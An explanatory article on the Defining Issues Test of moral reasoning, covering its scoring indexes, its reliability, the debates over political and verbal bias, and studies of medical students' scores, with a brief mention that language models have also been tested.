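# Moral reasoning tests for professional trainees and language models: what Defining Issues Test scores show

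## What is the Defining Issues Test, and how is it scored?

The Defining Issues Test, or DIT, is a questionnaire that measures how people think about moral dilemmas. James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published it in 1974, and by the end of the century about half a million people had taken it. Medical and dental schools have used it for decades to track their students' moral reasoning. Since 2023, computer scientists have also given it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A high score means that a person tends to choose appeals to shared moral principles as the most important considerations in a dilemma. The score does not depend on what the person decides to do.

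*DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), which introduced the revised version of the test, includes one of its stories in full. During a famine in a village in northern India, Mustaq Singh's family is close to starving. A rich man in the village is hoarding food until the price rises. Mustaq thinks about stealing an amount so small that the owner might never notice. The question is whether he should.

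The respondent marks an answer on a seven-point scale and then reads twelve short questions that someone might ask when making the decision. These include whether the community's laws ought to be upheld, whether any loving father would do the same, what values people are going to cooperate by, and whether the theft would do more good than harm when everyone is counted. Another is whether Mustaq knows a decent recipe for tree-bark soup. The test also deliberately includes a question that sounds deep but means nothing, about whether "the epitome of eating" can be reconciled with the culpability of stealing.

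The respondent rates each of the twelve items from "great" to "no" importance, then ranks the four most important. Four more stories follow in the revised version (DIT-2), about a reporter with damaging news about a candidate, a school board chair facing a dangerous public meeting, a doctor whose frail patient wants an overdose of painkiller, and students demonstrating against American foreign policy. The DIT-2 takes 30 to 45 minutes, according to *About the DIT*, a page from the University of Alabama's Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which now runs the test. The original version (DIT-1) has six stories and takes slightly longer.

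### Kohlberg's stages and his interview

The test is based on the theory of Lawrence Kohlberg, the American psychologist who taught Rest. Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops through six stages, grouped into three levels, and that a person's stage depends on the kind of reason they give, whichever action it supports. A stage 2 thinker and a stage 5 thinker might both tell Mustaq to take the food, for different reasons. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the stages. The last column of the table shows how Rest's group later regrouped them.

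| Stage | Kohlberg's level | What settles the question | Pattern scored by the DIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preconventional | Avoiding punishment | None |
| 2 | Preconventional | One's own needs, and favours returned | Personal interest |
| 3 | Conventional | Approval and good relationships | Personal interest |
| 4 | Conventional | Law, authority and social order | Maintaining norms |
| 5 | Postconventional | Fair agreements and rights, even against existing law | Postconventional |
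| 6 | Postconventional | Universal principles of justice | Postconventional |

Kohlberg measured moral reasoning with the Moral Judgment Interview (MJI), in which a person hears a dilemma, says what the character should do and explains why. A trained coder then assigns a stage to the explanation. The coding was hard, and Kohlberg spent the last decade of his life on a scoring system that works through four layers to remove the content of an answer and leave only the form of the reasoning. He thought the effort worthwhile, and at one point called the scoring of interviews "relatively error-free".

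Rest's questionnaire began, as its makers admit, as a cheap substitute for Kohlberg's interview. Kohlberg used to compare getting a measure of moral development from ticks on a form to turning lead into gold. But over the years Rest's group came to think that the interview was the weaker instrument. Thoma (2023), in *Measuring Moral Judgments from a Neo-Kohlbergian Perspective*, recalls that four of them met every week in the late 1990s to review their research: Rest, the psychologists Darcia Narvaez and Stephen Thoma, and Muriel Bebeau, who worked on ethics teaching in the health professions.

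Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, argue against interviews. Interviews depend on people being able to see their own reasoning and put it into words, and a good deal of psychological research suggests that they can't. In one experiment, people were shown irregular shapes too briefly to notice them, and later preferred those shapes to new ones without knowing why. Experts often can't explain how they solve problems in their own field, and three-year-olds speak grammatically without being able to state any rules of grammar. People get no credit in an interview for this kind of knowledge, which is called tacit.

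Rest's group also points to a pattern in interviewers' reports. Kohlberg's subjects sounded like John Rawls, the philosopher of justice whom Kohlberg admired. The subjects of Carol Gilligan, Kohlberg's best-known critic, sounded like feminists. A third team's subjects said they didn't reason about their moral actions at all. Rest's group suggests that perhaps people asked to explain themselves repeat whatever theory is current, and the psychologist then quotes them in support of it.

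Recognising an argument is easier than producing one. Kohlberg's interviews, which required people to produce their own arguments, hardly ever turned up stage 5 or 6 reasoning in any country. This was a problem for his theory, which defined the whole sequence of stages starting from the highest. A test that only requires people to recognise stage 5 or 6 reasoning finds much more of it.

Because the DIT asks people to recognize arguments rather than produce them, it can credit them with arguments they could never have built themselves, and someone can pick a phrase because it sounds right. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to know. A doctor who has to justify a decision to a family needs to produce reasons, and the DIT doesn't test that. Rest's group also concedes that the case against interviews doesn't prove that a multiple-choice form works any better, so the DIT needs its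 own supporting evidence.

### From six stages to three schemas

Rest also disagreed with Kohlberg about how moral reasoning develops, and had argued the point in a book as early as 1979. Kohlberg thought people move through stages one at a time, without skipping any or going back. Rest thought everyone uses several kinds of reasoning at once, and that people develop by using the simpler kinds less and the more advanced kinds more. He therefore asked how much a person uses each kind of reasoning, rather than which stage the person is in.

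In the late 1990s, Rest's group began to describe the kinds of reasoning as schemas instead of stages. In cognitive psychology, a schema is a general pattern stored in memory that helps people make sense of new cases. For example, knowing what restaurants are like helps people make sense of one they have never visited. The DIT scores three moral schemas.

Someone using the personal interest schema considers what each person in the story and their loved ones stand to gain or lose. The schema combines Kohlberg's stages 2 and 3 because items from the two stages cluster together in DIT data. Concern for family and friendship, which Kohlberg placed in his middle level, therefore falls in the DIT's lowest schema. Rest's group defends this by saying that the test is about what it calls macromorality, or how strangers and rivals can live together under common institutions. Loyalty and care belong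 to micromorality, the ethics of face-to-face life, which the group says its approach explains less well.

The maintaining norms schema is usually the first way teenagers understand how strangers can cooperate. People who use this schema believe that society needs rules that apply to everybody, that each person follows the rules expecting others to do the same, and that people in authority deserve obedience because of their office. They consider law or established practice a sufficient reason to act.

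Postconventional reasoning treats laws and customs as tools that people can change. Rest and colleagues list four elements. First, moral purposes come before conventions. Second, the reasoning must offer a positive ideal rather than merely reject the system. Third, a person must be able to justify that ideal to the others it affects, and it must stay open to criticism. Fourth, the rules themselves must be fair, since a law that applies equally to everyone can still favour some people over others.

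Kohlberg modelled his highest stage on Rawls. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) define postconventional thinking more loosely, and deliberately so, calling their definition "less daring, more tepid". It includes the libertarian Robert Nozick and the communitarian Michael Walzer as well as Rawls. It excludes Nietzsche, the view that moral claims only express feelings, and any appeal to God's will that its holders shield from scrutiny. Rest and colleagues still maintain that the postconventional schema is ethically better as well as later to develop. The claim that it is ethically better is philosophical, and test scores cannot establish it. Critics have also long suspected that the score rewards liberal politics or verbal skill.

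*Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* (Hren, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) cites an analysis of more than 44,000 questionnaires in which the items clustered around the three schemas, which is statistical support for the grouping.

This also explains why the twelve questions are so short. Each is a fragment of an argument, with just enough detail to activate a schema the reader already has. The question of what values will be the basis for cooperation, for example, suggests a whole line of thought to readers with a well-developed postconventional schema, but other readers find it vague and move on.

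### Judgment as one part of moral action

Rest distinguished judging well from behaving well. In his four-component model, which dates from the 1980s, a failure in any one component can stop a moral act. Suppose a medical student hears a surgeon give a patient a false account of a complication. The student has to notice the moral problem (sensitivity), work out what ought to happen (judgment), care about that more than about a good reference from the surgeon (motivation), and have the nerve and skill to speak up and keep at it (the capacity to carry the act through).

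The DIT measures only moral judgment. It presents a ready-made dilemma, so it hardly tests moral sensitivity. Yingling, Park and colleagues (2018) gave the test to new medical students in Illinois. Their paper, *Beyond cognitive measures*, likewise describes moral judgment as one central component of moral behaviour. Only evidence about conduct can show how closely it correlates with DIT scores.

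### Screening out careless answers

Some people fill in questionnaires badly, and Rest's group has seen answer sheets on which the marks formed a Christmas tree. Before computing any scores, the scorers check each questionnaire for four kinds of problems and discard it if they find too much of any one.

To detect random answering, scorers compare a respondent's ratings with their rankings. If someone ranks question 12 as the most important but rates two other questions above it, that makes two inconsistencies, each counting four points because it involves the first rank. Inconsistencies with the second rank count three points, those with the third count two, and those with the fourth count one. The total over five stories can range from 0 to 600, and anything above 200 disqualifies the respondent. Scorers also check for people who leave too much blank and for people who, in two or more stories,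 give nearly every question the same rating.

The fourth check uses the nonsense items. A respondent who gives them more than 10 ranking points in total is probably choosing items by how they sound, perhaps hoping for a high score. These items are a small part of the test, but they are its main safeguard against people simply picking impressive phrases. The check detects only a preference for meaningless phrases, so someone who has learned what a respectable principle sounds like would pass it.

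Rest and colleagues set the cutoffs by trial and error. They made up bogus questionnaires, some from random number tables, and adjusted the limits until none passed. They also wanted to exclude fewer real respondents. In their sample of 200, the older rules had removed 23 per cent of respondents, including 58 per cent of the ninth graders (14- and 15-year-olds). The newer rules removed 4 per cent.

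### The P score

The P score, the oldest index, is the percentage of ranking points that a respondent gives to postconventional items. It uses only the rankings and can be calculated by hand. In each story, the item ranked first gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. That makes 10 points per story and 50 across the five stories of DIT-2.

Suppose a respondent ranks postconventional items first and third in the famine story, for 6 points; second and fourth in the reporter story, for 4; first in the school board story, for 4; first and fourth in the doctor story, for 5; and third in the student story, for 2. The total is 21 points out of 50, which gives a P score of 42.

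The other 29 points went to other kinds of items. Personal interest and maintaining norms have their own scores, calculated the same way. These two scores and the P score don't quite add up to 100, because some points go to nonsense items or to a few items that express general hostility to the establishment. Yingling and colleagues' medical students averaged 19.1 for personal interest, 26.1 for maintaining norms and 50.6 for postconventional, which leaves about 4 per cent. Because the number of points is fixed, a gain for one schema means a loss for something else. A person's P score can therefore fall because they have come to care more about rules, even if they think no less of principles.

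### The N2 score

The P score ignores all the ratings, and it ignores what people think of the simpler items. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997), in *Alchemy and Beyond*, proposed an index that uses both. They had noticed that students on an ethics course at a dental school changed in two ways: they ranked principles higher, and they also became more dismissive of self-interested reasons. N2 adds the second change to the first:

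**N2 (before rescaling) = P + 3 × (M₅₆ − M₂₃) / SD**

M₅₆ is the respondent's average rating of the postconventional items (stages 5 and 6), M₂₃ is their average rating of the personal interest items (stages 2 and 3), and SD is the standard deviation (spread) of their ratings of all those items together. Higher ratings here mean greater importance. Dividing by the spread keeps people who use the ends of the scale from gaining an advantage over those who stay near the middle. The final step rescales the result so N2 has the same average and spread as P did in a reference sample of 1,115 people.

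The N2 formula makes sense if P is entered as average points per story, from 0 to 10, rather than as a percentage. The authors say they triple the second part because its spread across people is about a third of P's, so tripling makes the two parts count equally. But the second part can hardly go beyond 2 in either direction, so even tripled it would barely change a percentage. The published correlations between P and N2 (about .95) also fit the points reading, since they would be almost perfect if P were a percentage.

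The respondent with a P score of 42, or 4.2 points per story, might give postconventional items an average rating of 3.9 and personal interest items 2.7, with a spread of 1.2. The second part of N2 would then be (3.9 − 2.7) / 1.2 = 1, and the total would be 4.2 + (3 × 1) = 7.2. Another respondent with the same rankings would also have a P score of 42, but if they rated both kinds of item at 3.9, their N2 total would be only 4.2.

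In the 1997 comparison, N2 separated educational groups more sharply than P and picked up more change after ethics courses. It predicted social behaviour no better than P, and attitudes to law and order slightly worse. The researchers had chosen N2 after trying dozens of indexes on the same body of classic studies, a procedure that makes the chosen index look better than it is. The 1999 study of DIT-2 used new respondents, though, and N2 again correlated more closely with education than P did (.69 against .62). Part of that gap may come from the gentler screening, which kept more of the youngest, lowest-scoring people. Calculating N2 also requires a computer. The manual for DIT-1 explains only the P score, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, and researchers who want the other scores send their data to the Center.

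### The seven types

The Center also gives each respondent a type from 1 to 7, based on which schema the person prefers and how clearly they prefer it. Types 1, 4 and 7 are "consolidated": the person separates the three kinds of item sharply and favours personal interest, maintaining norms or postconventional items respectively. Types 2, 3, 5 and 6 are "transitional", meaning the person separates them less sharply. The scheme had only six types in 1999. The measure of sharpness compares how much a person's ratings differ between schemas with how much they differ within each one. Rest's group adapted it from Georg Lind, a German psychologist whose Moral Competence Test measures a related kind of consistency.

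The types provide information that P leaves out. Consolidated respondents, who have settled on one schema, find the dilemmas easier and answer more consistently across parts of the test and across stories. This is true whichever schema they hold, whether they firmly uphold rules or firmly criticize them.

### What random answers would score

Someone who ranks the items at random will, on average, get a P score above zero. If 3 of the 12 items in a story are postconventional, each rank has a 3 in 12 chance of going to one of them, so on average they receive a quarter of the points. The random baseline for that story is therefore 25. If 4 of the 12 items are postconventional, it is 33.3.

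Tanmay and colleagues report that three of the DIT-1 stories have only three postconventional items each. The fourth rank in those stories has to go to another kind of item, so the highest possible P score on DIT-1 is 95 rather than 100. If the other three stories have four postconventional items each, the baseline for the whole test is about 29. DIT-2 is built much like DIT-1, so its baseline is probably similar.

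Many real groups have averages not far above that, but such an average doesn't show that their members were guessing. A person who ranks a postconventional item second in every story, and no other postconventional item in the top four, scores exactly 30 while answering consistently. A group in which half the members score 45 and half score 15 also averages 30.

Random answers would not vary systematically with a respondent's year of study or sex. The second-year medical students whom Hren and colleagues tested in Zagreb had average P scores between 32 and 35, but in a comparison of all six years, third-year students scored higher than the rest, and women scored higher than men. Random answers to one story also wouldn't predict answers to the next, whereas real respondents' scores are correlated across stories. Some groups even score below the baseline for random answering. In the 1999 study,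 ninth graders averaged 23 on DIT-1, even after the strict checks had removed more than half of them. Only about twenty were left, so the figure is rough, but a score below the baseline suggests a real preference for other kinds of reason.

The baseline is more of a problem when interpreting a single person's score. Someone who ranked items at random in all six DIT-1 stories would score between 20 and 38 about two times in three, so we can learn very little from one P score of 35.

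### What people usually score

The older norms, from the 1990 DIT-1 manual, range from about 20 for junior high school pupils to between 53 and 63 for graduate students, with college students and average adults in between. The later studies used smaller samples drawn from narrower groups.

| Group | Test | Average P score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high school pupils | DIT-1 | about 20 | Tanmay and colleagues, from the 1990 manual |
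| Senior high school pupils | DIT-1 | about 30 | the same |
| College students and average adults | DIT-1 | 40 to 46 | the same |
| Graduate students | DIT-1 | 53 to 63 | the same |
| New college students, southern US | DIT-1 | 28.7 | Rest and colleagues |
| Final-year college students, southern US | DIT-1 | 33.7 | the same |
| Graduate and professional students, Midwest | DIT-1 | 53.9 | the same |
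| Second-year medical students, Zagreb, 2002–2004 | DIT-2 | 32.3 to 35.2 | Hren and colleagues |
| New medical students, Illinois, 2017–2018 | DIT-2 | 50.6 | Yingling and colleagues |

Scores and backgrounds vary a lot within the groups that the manual ranks. Final-year students at one southern university scored well below the range for college students. The Midwestern graduate group consisted mostly of dental students, with some seminarians and three moral philosophers.

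*Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) updated the DIT-2 norms using data from 73,740 respondents tested between 2011 and 2020. Scores still tend to rise with education, but the authors describe the trend as general "but not consistent". Women had higher postconventional and N2 scores than men at every education level and in every age group.

The Illinois medical students, a newer sample, averaged 50.6, which is between 2 and 12 points below the old graduate range. However, they took the test at the start of medical school, when they had only a college education, and their average is high compared with the old college range. The gap is therefore not good evidence of a decline between generations. What counts as "graduate level" depends heavily on which graduates, which version of the test and which decade are used for comparison.

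### Reliability and the gain over college

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of how well the parts of a test agree with one another. It is close to 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. For DIT-1, Rest and colleagues found an alpha of .76 to .78 for P and .80 to .83 for N2, in two samples of about a thousand people each. DIT-2 is similar, at .81 for N2. When people take the test twice, their scores correlate to about the same degree. A short form of DIT-1 with only three stories is noticeably less reliable, at around .64 for P.

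These figures are adequate for comparing groups but poor for judging individuals. With a reliability of .78 and a spread like that of the Illinois students, chance alone would typically move a person's P score by about 7 points, and an error of about 14 points would not be unusual, so a student whose score drops from 50 to 43 may not have changed at all.

Groups do change, most clearly during college. In one study of 263 students, the average P score rose from 35.8 in their first year to 45.8 in their last. A review of a dozen such studies, covering 755 students, found an average gain of .80 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Rest and colleagues call it one of the most dramatic gains of any variable tracked through college. The students in that review attended liberal arts colleges, where discussing ideas of this kind is a good part of the curriculum, so gains may well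 be smaller at other colleges. Still, by the time researchers looked closely at medical students, they had come to expect a rise of about ten points over four years of higher education.

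## Does the score measure moral reasoning, politics or verbal skill?

A ten-point rise in DIT score over four years of college is hard to interpret because students change in other ways at the same time. They get used to reading difficult prose, and they may move to the left, since people with more education tend to hold more liberal views. Either change might lead students to rank different items first without any growth in moral reasoning, and critics of the DIT have argued for both explanations. Others object that the scale favours one moral outlook, so people with different values get low scores however well they reason.

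### The overlap with politics

Nobody disputes that liberals tend to score higher on the DIT. Rest and colleagues reviewed several dozen correlations between DIT scores and political attitudes, and typically found values between .40 and .65. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is 16 to 42 per cent. The real overlap is probably larger, because measurement error weakens correlations. If the DIT and the political questionnaires each have a reliability of about .8, the underlying traits correlate at .50 to .81 and share 25 to 66 per cent of their variation. That is a large overlap, but even at the top of this range about a third of the variation is not shared.

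*Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgement* (Kunka, 1985) describes an argument that the psychologists Robert Hogan and Nicholas Emler made in 1978. Hogan and Emler largely accepted that children develop through Kohlberg's first three stages. But they argued that the difference between conventional and postconventional thinkers among adults is just the difference between conservatives and liberals, and that Kohlberg had unknowingly put his own liberal values at the top of the scale.

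Rest's group replies that two things can be correlated without being the same, as height and weight are. Their theory also predicts the correlation. People who move from maintaining norms to postconventional reasoning stop supporting authorities unconditionally and start holding them to account, and therefore usually find liberal positions more appealing. The group lists the link with political attitudes among its seven criteria for a valid test of moral judgment, so it treats the correlation that Emler counts against the test as evidence that the test works.

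*Moral Judgment, Personality, and Attitude to Authority*, by Quintana and colleagues, reports a finding that fits that explanation poorly. Adolescents took the DIT and answered questions about their attitudes to their mothers, their fathers, the police and the government. More conservative adolescents tended to have lower DIT scores, but the scores had no relation to attitudes to any of these authorities. Rest's group wasn't quite thinking of feelings about parents, but one would expect a change in how people think about authority to affect their view of the government.

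A better way to separate moral judgment from politics is to test whether DIT scores still predict anything among people with the same politics. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) tried this in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, which studied a conservative Baptist church and a liberal United Church of Christ church in the same neighbourhood of Minneapolis–St Paul. They mailed questionnaires to 100 members of each church, and 96 people remained after strict checks for missing and inconsistent answers. They then repeated the study with 62 students at a public university.

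Besides taking the DIT, people rated their politics from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative) and answered questions about how literally they took Christian teachings. The predicted outcome was support for civil liberties, scored from 40 to 200 on questions about abortion, free speech, the rights of homosexual people, religion in schools and similar disputes.

| Average | Baptists | United Church of Christ | Students |
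|---|---|---|---|
| P score | 32.4 | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Self-rated conservatism (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.09 | 2.85 |
| Support for civil liberties (40–200) | 128.4 | 149.7 | 159.2 |

Among the churchgoers, the P score correlated with support for civil liberties at .65, slightly more strongly than self-rated politics did (.58, ignoring the sign). With politics and religious belief held constant, each extra point of P still went with about 0.6 of a point more support for civil liberties. Among the students, the figure was about 0.3, and self-rated politics was the strongest predictor. Together, the P score, politics and religious belief accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in support for civil liberties among churchgoers and 68 per cent among students.

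The P score's added predictive power suggests that moral reasoning and political identity are not the same thing, but the researchers measured politics with a single five-point question. People who circle 4 can differ a good deal in how conservative they are, and the P score may pick up differences that the question misses. The outcome, a civil liberties scale, is also political. Its author tried out 112 controversial items and kept the 30 that best separated a group that supported civil liberties from one that supported them selectively. Narvaez and colleagues considered measuring politics with a longer list of policy questions but decided against it, partly because the list would have looked too much like the outcome. That reason is sensible, but without a finer measure of political outlook, the study can't show that the DIT predicts anything beyond what such a measure would.

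The Baptists reported slightly more education than the members of the liberal church, but their average P score was nine points lower, so education can't explain the gap. The data fit two explanations. The conservative church may attract and form people whose moral thinking is less developed, or the test may score people lower for being conservative Christians.

*Stages of moral judgment development* gives the developmental reading some support. It applied a statistical model to 55,319 DIT cases and found that the order of the stages fitted the theory well. Politics alone wouldn't obviously put self-interest at the bottom and law in the middle. But Hogan and Emler already accepted development through the early stages, so the dispute is about the top of the scale, where ranking the stages by development or by liberalism would give much the same order.

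The test's makers also know that high scorers tend to agree about what the characters in the test's dilemmas should do. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, professional philosophers and political scientists got the highest P scores in early studies, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end of the measure. These experts were "quite consistent" about whether the characters should act. The Center now counts how many of a respondent's choices match theirs and calls the count "Humanitarian/Liberalism".

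This agreement doesn't enter the P score directly, but it weakens the claim that the score measures reasons alone. Kunka raises the same doubt about the best-known DIT-1 story, in which Heinz could save his dying wife by stealing a drug, and asks whether anyone could give a plausible postconventional argument for putting the inventor's property above her life. Defenders point out that people don't move steadily towards one answer across all six stages, but Kunka notes that this doesn't answer critics who are concerned only with adults.

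### Answering as somebody else

In 1983, Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone tested the political explanation by having students take the DIT as themselves and again as someone with different politics would. On Kohlberg's theory, people who reason conventionally can't reach the postconventional level by pretending, because they haven't yet developed that way of thinking. But students who answered as a political radical raised their P scores. The researchers concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes are, in words that Narvaez and colleagues quote, "by and large one and the same thing".

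In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) had 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture answer from their own perspective and from a contrasting one. Markoulis interpreted the results as support for Emler. An accounting ethics experiment, *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), also found evidence of political bias in the DIT.

Rest's group replied in 1995 and again in 1999, after Emler had run another experiment of the same kind. In *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) concede that the research "clearly demonstrates" that instructions can shift people's scores. They deny that this is direct evidence about the test's validity, because a person who imitates a radical is doing a different task from a person who says what they think, and researchers normally interpret only the second kind of answer.

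The strength of this reply depends on whether the DIT is more like an ability test or a personality questionnaire. Someone who can't do long division won't manage it by pretending to be an accountant, but a shy person can easily fill in a personality questionnaire as an extravert would. The questionnaire may still work well for people who answer honestly. Emler's results suggest that, for adults, the DIT is more like the personality questionnaire. If so, the reply holds for ordinary scores, but a low score no longer shows that a person is unable to recognise postconventional arguments, because they may know them well and think something else matters more.

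Two studies of faking seem to suggest otherwise. In 1975 Colin McGeorge had students take the DIT while trying to look as good or as bad as possible. They could lower their scores but not raise them. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer as a person with high or low principles of justice would. They couldn't raise their scores either, which Hau took as support for Kohlberg's view that the score reflects a capacity and not just a preference.

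These results can be reconciled. A student who thinks conventionally and tries to seem highly principled will choose the items they already consider most principled, which may well be the ones about upholding the law. Nothing in the instruction shows them that the test classifies those items differently. Being told to answer as a radical helps much more, because it leads the student to pass over the items about law and social order and rank others instead. Some of those will be postconventional, even if the student has only a vague idea of what they mean.

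Age may matter too. Hau's students were young adolescents, many of whom may not have understood the higher items, whereas Emler's were at university. Inability to understand the items could therefore hold down a 13-year-old's score, while preference could explain much of the variation among adults. Rest's group has found that DIT scores correlate in the .60s with tests of how well people understand moral arguments. That correlation is strong, but many adults could still understand a principled argument and rank another consideration above it.

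The DIT can't fully distinguish knowing an argument from holding it. When a conservative student imitates a radical, the student's P score rises but their convictions don't change. The same could happen if a student, without being told to, gives the answers they guess an ethics teacher would like. Anonymous testing removes much of the motive for this, but it can't show whether a student who ranks a principle first would give anything up for it.

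### Verbal ability

The items are short, abstract and sometimes oddly worded, so good readers probably have an advantage. Rest's group says the test requires only the reading level of a 12-year-old, but reading an item is easier than recognizing the larger argument it belongs to.

Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, studied two samples of adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent of intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the DIT than peers of average ability and college freshmen four or five years older. The researchers compared several explanations and found that the advantage seemed to come from verbal ability. They could not confirm that the DIT measures anything distinct from verbal ability, and advised anyone who studies moral reasoning to include a verbal test.

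Clever adolescents may well really reason about morality in a more advanced way, and get there sooner because they are good with words. Verbal ability would then be a cause of moral development rather than a competing explanation for DIT scores. But the scores should still provide information that a vocabulary test doesn't.

Rest and colleagues say DIT scores measure something beyond verbal ability. They cite a review of more than 20 studies in which the scores predicted the outcomes on their list of validity criteria better than verbal ability or general intelligence alone could. This contradicts Sanders and colleagues less than it seems to, because verbal ability might explain why one group scores far above another even if the remaining differences between people of equal ability still carry some information. The review is good evidence that the DIT is more than a vocabulary test. It is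 weaker evidence that the extra information is about moral development, because the criteria include political attitudes, which a test of liberalism would also predict better than a vocabulary test.

Changes in scores over time are harder to explain by verbal skill. Rest's group reports that a ten-year study found gains among people who had not gone to college as well as among those who had. But scores don't reliably rise with age alone. Hren and colleagues tested 298 Croatians aged 18 to 27 who had never attended university and found almost no correlation between age and score (.02). Verbal skill is also a poor explanation for any fall in scores during a degree, because students in their early twenties don't normally lose verbal skill.

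The objection that the score measures verbal skill is strongest when researchers compare groups with very different schooling or ability. It is weaker when they compare students in the same class, who have all met the same entrance requirements, and weakest when the same people take the test twice.

### Whose morality is at the top?

Even a test unaffected by politics or vocabulary would have to rank some reasons above others. The DIT ranks shared principles above law, and law above personal loyalties. In *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology?*, a 2010 opinion piece for the National Association of Scholars, Mitchell Langbert complains that this makes Kant and Mill morally more mature than Hume, Aristotle or Hegel, and highly educated philosophers more mature than fundamentalist ministers.

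Rest's group can point to its looser definition of postconventional thinking, which allows ideals based on virtue, care, religion or the study of particular cases, and so in principle includes Aristotle and many religious thinkers. But scores depend on the test's items, not the definition, and Rest wrote the DIT-1 items in the early 1970s, long before his group loosened the definition.

The scoring still puts fundamentalists at a disadvantage by design. In the story about the dying patient, one item is the idea that only God can decide whether someone should live or die. A believer who sincerely ranks it first gives it 4 of the story's 10 points, and those points do not count as postconventional under Rest's definition, however long the believer has thought about it. One defense of this scoring is that people who disagree about God need reasons they can share. The scoring key depends on that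 view, which is respectable in political philosophy but open to dispute.

Kohlberg built his theory on interviews with boys and men. In 1982, Carol Gilligan argued that women more often think about moral problems in terms of care and responsibility within relationships, which Kohlberg placed at stage 3. Her argument implies that his scale would make women look less mature than men, which researchers can check.

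Women don't look less mature than men on the DIT. Rest's group puts the share of variation due to sex at under half of one per cent, with the difference favouring women. In the later norms from Gungordu and colleagues, men score higher on personal interest, the schema that contains most of the concern for relationships. In the Zagreb study, women had slightly higher postconventional scores. The correlation between sex and score was .20 among medical students and .12 among people outside university, which, when squared, gives 4 and about 1.4 per cent of the variation.

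So Gilligan's charge that the scale marks women down fails, at least for the DIT. But equal averages for men and women have no bearing on whether care for particular people should rank below impartial principle, which is an ethical question, so that part of the criticism remains. A nurse of either sex who thinks loyalty to a patient comes first will lose points. The group's own reservation about face-to-face ethics is relevant because much of medicine happens face to face.

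The cultural objection has more evidence. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries, nearly all of which had used Kohlberg's interview. The lower stages appeared almost everywhere, but Snarey found no stage 5 reasoning in village and tribal societies. He thought the scoring system explained at least part of this gap, which could otherwise be read as less moral development, because it could miss principled reasoning that appealed to the community and not to individual rights. Members of Israeli kibbutzim, for example, gave communal arguments that didn't count as postconventional under the scoring manual.

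The DIT's recognition format brings out more postconventional reasoning, but it doesn't remove the possible cultural bias, since Americans working from Kohlberg's stages still chose the arguments. Rest's group dropped Kohlberg's claim that everyone goes through the same sequence, and treats similarity between cultures as a question for research. The group also accepts that communities may reasonably arrive at different common moralities. This more modest position makes it harder to justify ranking one country above another.

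Medical students in Illinois scored on average more than 15 points higher than those in Zagreb. But the Croatian students had come almost straight from school, while the Americans already had college degrees. The two groups also took the test in different languages, and the Croatian translators had altered small parts of three of the five stories to suit local conditions. The gap is therefore very weak evidence of which group reasons better. Comparing students in one country who take the same version of the test at different points in their training is much safer.

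## Do moral reasoning scores stall or fall in medical school?

Some writers on medical education claim that medical students' moral reasoning scores stay level while other students' scores rise. This is easily confused with the claim that medical students' scores fall, so that new doctors reason worse than they did as applicants, which has much weaker evidence behind it.

A score that stays level through medical school is more surprising when students start medicine younger. American medical students already have a college degree, so most have probably made the usual ten-point college gain before they arrive. Croatian and Japanese students begin medicine almost straight from school, and students at the University of Sherbrooke in Quebec begin after two years of junior college. These students are in medical school during the years when other students' scores rise, so a level score is harder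 to attribute to gains they had already made.

### The studies that found no rise

The worry that moral reasoning scores stall or fall in medical school began with very small samples. Donnie Self, an ethics teacher at Texas A&M University, and several colleagues used Kohlberg's interview, the MJI. Self, Schrader and colleagues tested 20 veterinary students at the beginning and end of their course and did not find the expected rise (*Study of the influence of veterinary medical education on the moral development*, 1991). Self, Schrader and colleagues did the same with 20 medical students, about two-fifths of their class (*The moral development of medical students*, 1993).

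The medical students' average score rose by 18.5 points, on a scale where 100 points make one stage. The rise was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that medical education had "somehow inhibited" the students' moral reasoning. A sample of 20 students is weak support for that conclusion. In a later study of Canadian medical students, MJI scores had a standard deviation of about 40 points. If these students varied as much, and their two scores correlated at .5, the margin of error on the average change would be about 19 points either way. The true gain could then have been anything from nothing to more than a third of a stage, so the study does not show that there was no rise.

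By 1996 the wording of the finding was a little stronger. *Further Exploration of the Relationship Between Medical Education and Moral Development* (Self, Baldwin and Wolinsky, 1996) said the pilot study indicated that medical education "appears to inhibit" moral development. It called for more research and more attention to how medical schools are organized.

Their next retest study, *Clarifying the Relationship of Medical Education and Moral Development* (Self, Olivarez and Baldwin, 1998), found that scores rose instead. The 95 Texas A&M medical students in the study took the DIT three times, averaging 47.7 when they arrived, 53.7 after a required ethics course in the first semester, and 56.5 at the end of the fourth year. Both increases were statistically significant. The total gain of 8.8 points is nearly as large as the usual gain over four years of college, and most of these students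 had already been to college.

Self and colleagues suggested that the ethics course, in which small groups discussed moral dilemmas, was the main reason scores rose. The timing fits, since 6 of the 8.8 points came in the first few months. But every student took the course, so there was no comparison group, and retaking the same test so soon might also have raised scores a little. The students gained another 2.8 points over the following three years or so, which included their clinical training. If clinical training normally lowered scores, we would expect at least some of the early gain to disappear.

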